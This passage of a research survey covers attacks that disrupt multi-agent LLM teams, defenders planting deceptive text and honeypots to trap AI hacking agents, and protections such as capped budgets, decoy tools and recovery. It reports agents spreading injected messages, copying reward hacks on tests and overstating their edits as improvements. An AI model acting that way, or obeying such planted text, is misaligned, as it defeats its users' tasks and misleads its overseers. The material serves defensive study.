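The contradicting agents succeeded in 4% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. A single Byzantine agent did more harm than two contradicting agents, perhaps because the other agents can tell from a contradiction that something is wrong. In both frameworks, a coordinator reduced the effect of contradictions but made much less difference against a Byzantine agent.

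Small differences in these rates mean little because GPT-4o judged the outcomes. It agreed least with human judges on the contradicting-agents attack, where its F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) was 75%.

Kavathekar and colleagues also combine safety and usefulness in one score. For each attack, they start from the shares of runs in which the team refused at once ($R_1$), refused partway ($R_2$), carried on without the attack succeeding ($F$), or fell for the attack ($A$):

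$$R_1 + 0.5R_2 - 0.5F - A$$

They rescale this to between 0 and 100 and average it over all six attacks in the benchmark to get a safety score $S$. Usefulness $U$ is the average share of the necessary tools that the team calls correctly when it isn't under attack. The final score is the harmonic mean, $2SU/(S+U)$, which is low if either part is low. GPT-4o with AutoGen's coordinator scored 36.5 for safety and 79 for usefulness, giving a final score of 50.

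The safety score works better for hijacking than for disruption. If two agents contradict each other but the team still completes the user's task, the attack has failed, yet the run lowers the score because there was no refusal. Refusing the task would raise the score, although the user would get nothing. Llama 3.1 8B in CrewAI had the highest final score, 80.7, largely because it refused so often.

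### Messages that spread

Some attacks try to disable a whole team from one entry point. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a message that keeps an agent busy repeating it and makes the agent send it to every other agent within reach. Those agents then do the same.

They compared this message with a simpler one that ordered an agent to repeat an action and ask the others to do the same. The table shows the share of agents that stopped doing anything else when all agents could read each other's messages, averaged across four models and two frameworks.

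| Team size | Spreading message | Simpler order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 80% | 83% |
| 5 agents | 72% | 74% |
| 10 agents | 61% | 47% |

The spreading message had an advantage only in the largest teams. Part of the decline with team size occurs because the agent that first receives the message makes up a third of a team of three but only a tenth of a team of ten. When agents could talk only to certain colleagues, the spreading message blocked 72% to 95% of agents on average, depending on the layout, while the simpler order blocked 42% to 75%. The simpler order seems to get lost more easily when it has to pass through several agents.

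The agents were chatting without a task to finish, so these rates don't measure how often a team would fail. A team whose members all do the same job might only slow down after losing six of ten agents, while a team whose members each do a different job could be stopped by losing one.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined how cheating on programming tests spreads. In networks of 256 agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for other agents. When planted honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% without warnings.

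Current models can therefore still pick up bad behaviour from each other, even when their instructions forbid it. But cheating helped these agents pass a faulty test that honest code could not. A blocking message offers no such benefit, so it might spread less well. Copying also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 smaller tests and never copied it.

### Which structures tolerate a faulty member

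Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, took six existing systems of two to five agents and made one agent in each produce subtle errors. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in open discussions and 23.7 in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next.

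These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of a hierarchy. In one of the chains, the faulty agent was the only programmer, and the agent after it could only test the code. In one of the hierarchies, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, so the judge also heard an answer from a working agent. The chains and the discussions also each included a system tested only on programming, where errors did the most damage. Having a second answer may matter more than having a hierarchy. In some debates, deliberate errors improved the result, by up to 12.1%.

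*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving every team five agents with the same model and task. It replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and counted how many later decisions changed. Chains again did badly. With Qwen3-8B, a biased answer from the first agent changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions. When all agents could talk to each other, replacing up to three of the five answers had little effect, and replacing four changed about 12% of decisions.

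In a star network, where all messages go through a central agent, a biased answer from that agent changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions. Biased answers from up to three of the four outer agents hardly affected the central agent.

Open discussion did much worse in *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in six frameworks, and in five of them every agent ended up relying on it, even when the team included reviewers. In discussions, this took at most three rounds. They model the spread by giving each colleague who repeats a claim an independent chance $\beta$ of convincing an agent. If $k$ colleagues repeat it, the chance that the agent accepts it is

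$$1 - (1 - \beta)^k$$

For open discussion, the estimated $\beta$ is 0.37, so one colleague would convince an agent 37% of the time and three would do so 75% of the time.

The two studies differ in what the agents could know for themselves. The agents in *Corrupting Ties* all had the information needed for a decision, and in the open discussions they decided before hearing from anyone else. In the study by Xie and colleagues, an agent had little reason to doubt a plausible notice about a data source. More discussion helps if it brings in independent evidence, but it spreads the error faster if everyone is repeating the same claim. For example, three researchers could outvote a false noise rating for a vacuum cleaner if each had measured the noise, but not if they had all read the same report.

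The position of the faulty agent matters in both studies. In two star-shaped frameworks tested by Xie and colleagues, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent, while one that began with an outer agent reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The blocking message of Zhou, Li and colleagues also spread furthest in a star layout, reaching 95% of agents.

No agent layout is safest for everything. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which measured harmful actions rather than disruption, found that star layouts were riskiest on web tasks and chain layouts were riskiest on programming tasks. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also warns that tests on a single layout can mislead.

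### What access the attacker would need

Many of these experiments give the attacker extensive access. Kavathekar and colleagues changed the private instructions of two agents, Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's profile or altered its messages, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues wrote into agents' instructions, memory and reasoning. Inside one company, someone who can do this is probably an employee with administrative rights or an intruder. That person has more direct ways to do harm, so making one agent slightly unreliable is only worthwhile if the damage has to look like an ordinary mistake.

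An outsider is more likely to influence an agent through something the agent reads. Xie and colleagues also tested this by placing false claims in prompts, documents or messages. Bare claims rarely affected the final result, but claims presented as company policy or an urgent security fix did so in 77% to 100% of cases in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. These rates are for claims planted at the start of the run, where they could do the most harm. A claim in a web page that only one researcher agent opens would probably affect the result less often.

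Web pages alone can also disrupt a team of agents. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack in which a shopping agent visits a review site that requires a second agent to take part in a verification. The second agent opens another page controlled by the attacker, which sends it back to the first agent. The two keep delegating to each other until they run out of steps. The attacker doesn't need control over either agent but does need to learn their roles, and uses the review site to ask for them.

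Someone controlling a whole agent to disrupt a team is much more plausible when the agents come from different companies, as in the teams Huang and colleagues describe. Each supplier writes its agent's instructions and can change them at any time, and the customer may see only the agent's messages. For example, a vacuum cleaner manufacturer could offer an agent that answers questions about its products but stalls whenever a customer's agent asks for a comparison with a rival's.

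Such an agent would usually be an outer member of the team, where a fault spreads least. The customer could also drop a supplier whose agent often failed. The danger is greater if the supplier provides the coordinator, or if its agent is the only source of something the others need. A customer could restrict what outside agents may send, but *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that defences against instructions that spread between agents can make the agents work together less well.

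## Defenders who disrupt attacking agents

In the attacks described so far, the agent worked for the victim, and an adversary wrote some of what it read. Criminals and professional security testers also use agents to break into networks. Such an agent learns about its target mostly from what the target sends back, such as version numbers, login messages, file names and errors. The network's owner controls this text and can use it to mislead the agent or keep it busy.

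The network's owner can't see which model the attacking agent uses or what instructions it has. But the owner sees every request that reaches the network and controls far more of the agent's context than someone who plants a passage in a product review.

Security teams already use honeypots, which are fake systems set up to attract intruders. Honest users have no reason to touch one, so any contact suggests a break-in. A honeypot mostly raises an alarm or wastes a human intruder's time, but it can also contain instructions meant for an attacking agent.

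### Mantis and its decoys

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, presented an early system of this kind, called Mantis. It works as follows:

1. Mantis runs a fake service with an obvious weakness next to the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins.
2. The intruder's agent scans the machine and tries the easiest target first.
3. Once the agent has broken into the decoy, the decoy adds instructions to its reply. Formatting codes hide them from a person at a terminal, but the model reads the raw text.
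4. The instructions either lead the agent into a tarpit or get it to run a command that gives the defender control of the intruder's machine.

The tarpit is a fake file system that keeps the agent going indefinitely by producing new folders with tempting names, whereas the command hijacks the agent. Mantis waits for the break-in because a break-in is good evidence of bad intent, and agents followed the instructions more readily once they seemed to be making progress.

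The researchers tested three agents running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet against three practice machines rated "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents took over the machine in 134 of 150 runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its aim in about 95%. Easy machines make this a harder test of the defence, because the real weakness can more easily draw the agent away from the decoy. In one run where the defence failed, an agent made errors in its attack on a fake login page, then abandoned it for the real file server.

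Pasquini and colleagues describe agents as exploring the tarpit indefinitely, but the researchers stopped every run after 30 rounds. They also made the tarpit more expensive to explore by returning thousands of folder names at a time. These long listings added the most expense for agents that reread their recent results in full, and less for one that summarised them.

Newer models are much better at spotting injected instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a well-known injection on a fake server and asked attacking agents to reveal which model they were running on. Five models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, made 30 attempts on the server, and none gave its real name. Every agent recognised the injection while it was still attacking. In 12 of the 21 runs the researchers could assess, the agent also concluded that the machine was a trap.

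Mantis, which this experiment did not test, might still work better than the injection used here, since its instructions pose as the next step of the attack and arrive only after a successful break-in. But the experiment also suggests a more durable approach. When the fake server required a model name before opening a session, the agents gave their real one in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the requirement as hostile during the attack. A demand that looks like part of the service apparently arouses less suspicion than an instruction addressed to the model.

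### Three kinds of planted text

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, rely mainly on text of this less conspicuous sort. Only one of their 15 techniques needs injected instructions. They group the techniques by purpose:

- Cloaks hide what matters. A false log entry may report that all known flaws have been fixed, or a file name may contain characters that people never see but that a model copies wrongly.
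- Honey reveals the intruder. A fake password can contain characters that a model and a person copy differently, so the login attempt shows which of them read it.
- Traps stall or break the agent. Examples are files that refer to each other in a circle, long lists of flaws that don't exist, and rare tokens that make some models produce nonsense.

In small trials, the agent PentestGPT followed a chain of 250 nested folders to the bottom. GPT-4o sometimes detected that a set of files formed a loop but followed it again to double-check. After three rounds it began to hallucinate hidden files, and after eight, hidden credentials. In another trial, a list of more than 2,000 files slowed every later step 60-fold because it stayed in the agent's history.

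Some traps are meant to make the attacking model refuse to continue, as the comments in malware are. One needs no deception because it is a notice that nobody may test the machine, and the model that read it replied that it was not authorised to continue. On GPT-4o, texts meant to cause a refusal worked about a third of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers framed them as injected instructions. This framing made most of the other techniques less effective, often because the model detected the manipulation.

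The researchers then placed 249 texts in 17 kinds of location and tested three agents on four models from 2024. The texts succeeded in 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. But false information counted as a success even if the agent only added it to its notes. That doesn't necessarily stop an attack, so the tests on whole machines are more informative.

### Eleven machines with and without the defence

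Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o on 11 practice machines, three times without the defence and three times with ten planted texts on each machine. The table shows how many of the three undefended runs passed each stage.

| Machine | Found a way in | Broke in | Found a way to full control | Took full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UbuntuX | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| VulBox | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
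| Shocker | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Corpnet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| DGPro | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CornHub | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Imagery | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tr4c3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hackme | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kermit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GitGambit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the defence, the agent failed at every stage on all 11 machines. The researchers report this as a 100% success rate for the defence, but the agent never broke into four of those machines even without it. The effect is still large on the other seven, where the agent broke in 14 times out of 21 without the defence and never with it.

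The stages must have been tested separately, since the agent took full control of CornHub three times without ever breaking in. The table therefore doesn't show how many complete takeovers the defence prevented. HackingBuddy, a simpler agent that is given access to a machine and only tries to gain full control of it, succeeded on three machines without the defence and on none with it.

An intruder who knows about these techniques can prepare for them. The researchers gave PentestGPT several kinds of help against planted texts, then measured how often the texts still worked and how often the agent wrongly avoided harmless text.

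| Help for the intruder | Planted texts that still worked | Harmless texts wrongly avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | Not measured |
| Passages from the paper | 78% | 9% |
| A prompt describing the techniques | 1% | 94% |
| Further training on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 14% | 25% |

An agent that avoids 94% of harmless text can't attack anything, so the warning stopped the traps by disabling the intruder. The majority vote looks like the best compromise. Even then, if each text works 14.19% of the time independently, the chance that at least one of ten works is

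$$1 - (1 - 0.1419)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

But an agent that recognises one false log entry will probably recognise similar ones, so the texts aren't independent and the true figure may be lower. The trade-off was also milder on some other models. Llama 3.1, given passages from the paper, avoided only 2% of harmless texts, and 52% of planted ones still worked.

### How much does deception add to an ordinary repair?

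*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared deception with removing the weakness that lets the intruder in, which neither of the two studies above did. The test used a simulated records service with a debugging page that leaked a working access key. A small model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, attacked the service in 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
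|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Gives out a fake key that raises an alarm | 0 | 19 |

Removing the leak accounts for all of the protection, while deception added detection. With the page removed, the theft failed but nobody learned who had attempted it, whereas the fake key let the service identify the agent in 19 sessions and block it for 15 minutes. In the remaining session, the agent tried a key that the service didn't recognise.

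The experiment could not have shown that deception added protection, because the repair alone had already reduced thefts to zero. Deception would be most useful when the owner doesn't know about a weakness, which is the situation Mantis assumes. Ghifiardi has little evidence on that case. In two earlier sessions, a 9.7-billion-parameter model attacked a service with both the real leak and some decoys. It ignored the decoys, read the real key and took the records within six requests.

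Two sessions with one small model can't overturn the Mantis results, but they suggest why the outcomes differ. The Mantis decoys looked like the easiest way in. In Ghifiardi's service, the real leak was as easy to use as the decoy, so the agent had no reason to look further. To protect a weakness the owner doesn't know about, a decoy has to be more attractive than the weakness, and the owner can't check whether it is.

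### Recognising a honeypot

A decoy may also fail because the agent recognises it. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested three open models of about 30 billion parameters on widely used honeypots. An agent correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt contained clues, and in 19% without them.

The clues were substantial. Ordinary software probed each service and labelled any known signs of a honeypot, and the prompt gave the model a rule for interpreting the labels. The model without clues received almost the same evidence but no labels or rule. The comparison therefore shows how much published knowledge about honeypots helps an agent, but it is weak evidence of how well the model can judge an unfamiliar decoy.

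Most of the improvement also came from fake industrial equipment, where the rate rose from 11% to 97%. The test included no real industrial equipment, so a model that called every such device a honeypot would always have been right. Only SSH, a common way to log in to a remote computer, had both real and fake versions in the test. Correct identification for SSH rose from 68% to 98%, and the model mistook the real service for a honeypot in 0.7% of cases. This is far better than the warned agents of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues did, probably because standard honeypots share known technical flaws, while a false log entry may look exactly like a real one.

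Ordinary honeypots disrupted some agents even though they weren't designed to. PentestGPT encountered 1,008 of them and reached no proper verdict on 626. It stalled on 511 of those and reported findings about a service it had never contacted on the other 115. The agent that Cordeiro and colleagues built reached a verdict every time, with or without clues, because fixed programs did its probing. How an agent's tools handle silence or an odd reply may matter as much as the model.

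An attacker who recognises a honeypot can attack it. The researchers found that a single malformed request froze one popular honeypot without leaving a trace in its log, and that an intruder could change what another honeypot reported. They told the developers before publishing. Decoys therefore add to the software an owner has to maintain.

*Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, examined whether agents avoid traps they have recognised. The researchers gave 21 models 174 written descriptions of systems, asked them what they would attack, and compared the answers with those of 47 human testers from an earlier study. According to the company's brochure on the study, *Hacking the Hackers*, the models chose the bait in 78.5% of cases and the people in 37%. When a model's reasoning mentioned that something might be a trap, the model still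 chose to attack it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps far more often than Llama 4 Maverick (98% against 10%) but fell for them slightly more often (73% against 68%).

These answers came from a questionnaire, where choosing bait has no consequences, whereas an agent in a real network might have instructions to stay hidden. The brochure is also marketing aimed at executives, and a questionnaire is not enough evidence for its recommendation to plant obvious bait everywhere.

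In the same study, bait made the human testers 22% less likely to pick out a real weakness, but had no such effect on the models, which tended to choose both the bait and the real weakness. This agrees with Ghifiardi's result that deception is more useful for detecting an agent than for stopping one.

### Stronger intruders, but no defenders

The machines in the Mantis tests were very easy to break into, and current models can break into far harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They worked without human help and with their safeguards off, though a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

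The network had no active defenders, and AISI had already noted that its simulated networks also lack defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The result therefore measures how well these models attack, but doesn't show whether false information or a tarpit would slow them down. The models might notice a circular set of files sooner than GPT-4o did, or recover from it faster, but a capable agent that investigates every lead thoroughly would also meet more of the traps. Testing the models on the same network with and without planted text would help settle this.

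### Legitimate agents in the same traps

Defenders who use honeypots assume that honest users will leave them alone, but that assumption is less safe for honest agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Two trials are too few to show how common the mistake is, but even a low rate could matter.

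Suppose a service handles 1,000 legitimate agent sessions for every 10 intrusions. If 95% of the intruders and 1% of the legitimate agents take the bait, about half of the alarms are false. A company can tolerate this if it only blocks the agent for 15 minutes, but not if it deletes the account or takes over the agent's machine.

Hiding the text from people makes this problem worse. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues recommend placing planted text where it won't confuse users, such as in unused settings or in comments that a browser doesn't display. A company's own agents read those places too. If a maintenance agent reads in a planted log entry that all known flaws have been fixed, it may skip an urgent repair. The company could tell its agents where the false entries are, but an intruder who gets hold of those instructions would also learn their locations.

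Mantis partly avoids this problem, because an agent receives the instructions only after breaking into a decoy. But it can also add hidden hints to a service's public greeting to attract intruders, and any agent that connects will read those. (Some developers use decoys the other way round and give their own agent fake tools, so that any use of one suggests an injection.)

### Striking back

The command that gives a defender control of the attacker's machine is the most contentious part of this work. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got all three agents in their main tests to run untrusted code on the attacker's machine without injecting any instructions. A defender could use this access to find out who is behind an attack or shut it down.

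Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, including the United States and Britain, and a defender who hacks an intruder's computer may be breaking the same law. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledge the legal and ethical concerns and ran their experiments on isolated machines. *Say Shibboleth*, which shares two authors with the Mantis paper, sets such methods aside as not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

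The ethical objection is strongest when the defender has the wrong target. Intruders often work from computers they have already broken into, so the machine running the agent may belong to another victim, such as a hospital. It may also belong to an authorized security tester, or to a customer whose agent took the bait by mistake. The defender usually can't tell these cases apart before striking, and the damage may be hard to undo. A practical objection is that a careful intruder can run the agent on an isolated machine with nothing worth taking over.

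A tarpit is easier to justify because it runs on the defender's own computer and the agent can leave. It can still harm a third party if it is meant to run up the intruder's bill and the intruder is using a stolen account, since the charges may fall on the account's owner. The defender can limit this risk by ending the session after a few minutes, once the alarm has gone off and the agent can't reach the real systems.

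## Protections: limits, outside checks and recovery

An agent's owner can try to prevent planted text from affecting a run, limit the resources a disrupted run uses, detect the disruption, or restore the task afterwards. Most published tests of these protections count hijackings or tokens. Fewer count how often the user still gets a finished task, which matters most to someone whose task has stalled.

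### Fixing the plan before reading

Some designs settle the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In CaMeL, for example, one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the web pages and fills in the values the program needs. For the vacuum cleaner comparison, the program might open three product pages, extract a price and a noise rating from each, and write the summary. A planted instruction to send an email would have no effect because the program has no step for sending one.

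A fixed plan doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a false noise rating, and it works poorly when something unexpected happens. For example, if a product page has moved, the agent may need a search that isn't in the plan.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several protections on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The table gives results for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The first two columns are averages over five fixed attacks.

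| Protection | Agent hijacked | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard, a filter for tool results | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PIPETTE, a training method | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

CaMeL nearly eliminated hijacking, but agents using it finished fewer tasks under attack than unprotected ones. He et al. think it blocks some legitimate tool calls that depend on what the agent has just read. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) cites other work that found a similar drop with CaMeL, from 84% to 77% of tasks completed.

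PromptGuard did more damage because when it flags a possible injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the data the agent needs. An attacker who only wants the task to fail could therefore plant an obvious hijacking attempt so that the filter discards that data.

### Training on repeated attacks

Developers also train models to resist injections. An automated program attacks a model and keeps every text that works. The developers then train the model to finish its task despite those texts.

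He et al. compared two attack programs on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working texts, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%.

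Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that this is 19 tasks against 11, and that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. In their three other comparisons, which used another model or another training method, the gap was only one or two tasks, and one comparison favoured the larger collection. All four compare two trained models, so they don't show that repetitive training is worse than none.

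He and colleagues suspect that PISmith kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete. The size of the collection alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Their own program, which is rewarded for finding new tricks, collected the most texts (8,299), and the same training on those texts lowered the worst hijacking rate to 20%. The collections also differed in other ways, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

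A side effect of this training may matter more for disruption. Llama-3.1-8B finished 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and 15.5% after learning to imitate correct runs that contained RL-Hammer's texts. He and colleagues suggest that models trained this way may learn to quit when harmless data contains anything phrased as a command.

The full method avoided this loss by training the model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Attackers who could rewrite their texts about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks. Nobody has tested whether the method helps against termination poisoning. A planted claim that a good comparison needs more sources might pass the check, because another search would appear to serve the request.

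### What a cap costs honest users

A cap works even if nobody recognises the attack. Each kind has a gap that another kind can cover.

| Cap on | What it interrupts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Loops and repeated tool calls | A decoy that lengthens a single step |
| Tokens | Decoys, filler and rereading | A tool that keeps the agent waiting |
| Time | Waiting and most long runs | Many expensive calls made quickly |
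| Spending | A growing bill | A cheap run that never finishes |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 to 50 steps as a typical cap. Whether a cap in that range is suitable depends on how many steps honest tasks take. As an invented example, suppose an agent receives 1,000 honest tasks a week: 600 lookups of 8 steps, 300 comparisons of 16 steps, 90 research tasks of 32 steps and 10 audits of 70 steps. Suppose also that a planted text multiplies the number of steps by 3.57, LoopTrap's average.

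| Step cap | Honest tasks cut off | Attacked lookup | Attacked comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | Stopped at 20 | Stopped at 20 |
| 30 | 100 | Finishes after 29 | Stopped at 30 |
| 40 | 10 | Finishes after 29 | Stopped at 40 |
| 80 | 0 | Finishes after 29 | Finishes after 57 |

A cap low enough to interrupt an attacked lookup also cuts off every research task and audit. These make up 10% of the agent's tasks but 27% of its work, and are probably the ones users would least like to do themselves. If attackers reach one task in 1,000, a cap of 20 steps ends about 100 legitimate tasks for each attack it interrupts. On an attacked lookup, the cap saves nine steps, but the user gets no answer.

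In the example, capping each kind of task at twice its normal length would interrupt all these attacks and no honest tasks. But the example assumes that all lookups are equally long, while real ones vary, and the harness would have to know the kind of task before the agent started. Li and colleagues add that attackers can adapt to a strict limit by adding less work to each step and spreading it over more steps.

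A cap also has to cover every resource that can run out. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a program that finds where an agent's code stores data. A language model then writes and revises requests until one makes the agent stop responding. The program found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. A user could exploit these flaws to exhaust memory or disk space.

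One agent limited each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 MB, but never deleted the files. About 34 such downloads, spread over several sessions, would fill the researchers' default 10 GB disk. An attacker could also leave the disk almost full, so that the next honest user's request would cause the failure and that user would seem responsible. Luo and colleagues also warn against very strict limits, because an agent reviewing the literature may need many large files. Their attacker types requests directly, so the study doesn't show how many of these flaws an attacker could trigger through planted text.

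### Budgets for each part of a task

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, avoid a single cap by dividing a task into parts and giving each part its own token budget:

1. Developers record how many tokens the parts of honest tasks need and set a reference amount near the top of that range.
2. When a part starts, it receives a budget based on that amount or on the size of its first request, whichever is larger. It receives this budget only once, even if the agent restarts or changes its plan.
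3. Before each model call, software outside the model adds the tokens the model will read to the longest reply it may write. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, the software doesn't make the call.
4. A part that runs out can draw on a separate reserve, which all parts share and nothing refills.

The third step prevents one long reply from exceeding the limit. If a part has 8,000 tokens left and the next call would read 6,000 and could write 4,000, the software stops before making the call.

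Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, mostly in customer service, with Qwen3.8-Flash. When not under attack, the agent finished 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task, with or without the defence. Results varied more under the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens, undefended and defended | Tasks finished, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|
| Padding in up to four tool results | 274,700, 212,800 | 57%, 43% |
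| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800, about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300, 207,200 | 43%, 48% |

The budgets worked best against a single huge result. Under repeated padding, they saved tokens but the agent finished fewer tasks, which would suit an attacker who wanted the tasks to fail. The false timeouts raised the undefended agent's token use by only about 22% but cut its success rate from 76% to 43%, so a spending cap would do little against them. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker who knew about the budgets could adapt to them.

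### Completion checks outside the model

In the same system, software, not the agent, determines whether a part of the task is finished, for example by checking the shop's database to see whether an order has changed. Statements in a tool result that the part is finished, or that it needs more work, don't affect this check.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured how much such a check adds. They had an agent repeatedly edit a website to increase signups from simulated visitors. After each edit, one of three judges decided whether to keep it. The site averaged 33.3 signups at the start.

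| Judge | Kept edits that brought no gain | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the changes | 44% | 86.7 |
| The measured number of signups | 0%, by design | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 37.5% of the edits that helped. Its mistakes disappeared when the researchers changed the goal to a list of visible requirements, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. A model can evidently judge completion well when the work itself shows whether it is complete, but otherwise has to guess.

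This pilot had three runs per judge and no attacker. Planted text would probably widen the gap, since it could mislead a judge that reads it but would not change a count of signups. The count also had a weakness. Removing email verification raised signups, so the change passed on that measure, but the stronger model's review included the objection that some of the new signups might not be genuine.

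A harness could also check the vacuum cleaner comparison against visible requirements: three products, a price and a source for each, and a summary of reasonable length. If the harness ended the run once the agent had met them, a planted demand for further coverage could not keep the agent working past that point, but these checks would not catch a false noise rating.

### Decoy tools and stalled progress

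Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield, published in May 2026, uses traps to look for hijacked agents, as defenders do with intruders. It gives the agent three fake tools that no legitimate task needs and plants five fake credentials. It also checks the values in each tool call against a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts. It raises an alarm if the agent uses a fake tool, a fake credential or an unapproved value.

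AgentShield caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 runs without an attack, all on GPT-4o-mini. The approved list raised more alarms than the fake tools, with 120 against 15 on GPT-4o-mini and 127 against 59 on GPT-5-mini. In another comparison in the paper, no attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded, so the count of 125 probably uses a looser definition of success.

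Attackers who knew about the traps got past them in 5 of 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3, but never on the two OpenAI models. In some of these cases, Llama added spaces to a bank account number, so it no longer matched the entry the software was checking for.

Rassul and Rashid didn't test disruption, and most of the attacks in this field wouldn't trigger the traps. For example, an agent that searches a fourth website, solves a Sudoku or converts money at a false rate uses only real tools and ordinary values.

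*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests detecting stalled progress by stopping an agent if its last three outputs are identical or its edits keep getting smaller. That should catch an attack that tells the agent to repeat its last action. A text that asks for a different check each time could evade the detector because the agent's output changes at every step, and Li and colleagues expect slow attacks to look like normal work on a hard task. A stricter detector would catch more of these attacks but also raise more false alarms.

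### Resuming an interrupted task

After a limit or an alarm stops a run, the harness can return no result, start again, or continue from a checkpoint, a saved record of earlier work. If the third product page stalled the agent, a checkpoint taken after the second page lets it continue without repeating its work on the first two. The checkpoint helps only if it doesn't contain the text that caused the problem.

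Chen and colleagues' software therefore builds a new context from facts it has verified and records of completed actions, instead of reloading the old conversation. It also checks whether an interrupted action took effect before allowing a retry. Without that check, an agent might book the same flight twice. The next table shows how many attacked tasks the defended agent finished across all strengths of each attack.

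| Attack | With recovery | Without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Padding in several tool results | 58% | 21% |
| One oversized tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

The undefended agent finished 57% of its tasks even under the heaviest padding, so limits without recovery prevented more work than the attack itself did. Recovery needed fairly few tokens, using between 19% and 39% of the reserve. However, the experiment switched the whole recovery system on or off, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the clean context and how much from the additional tokens.

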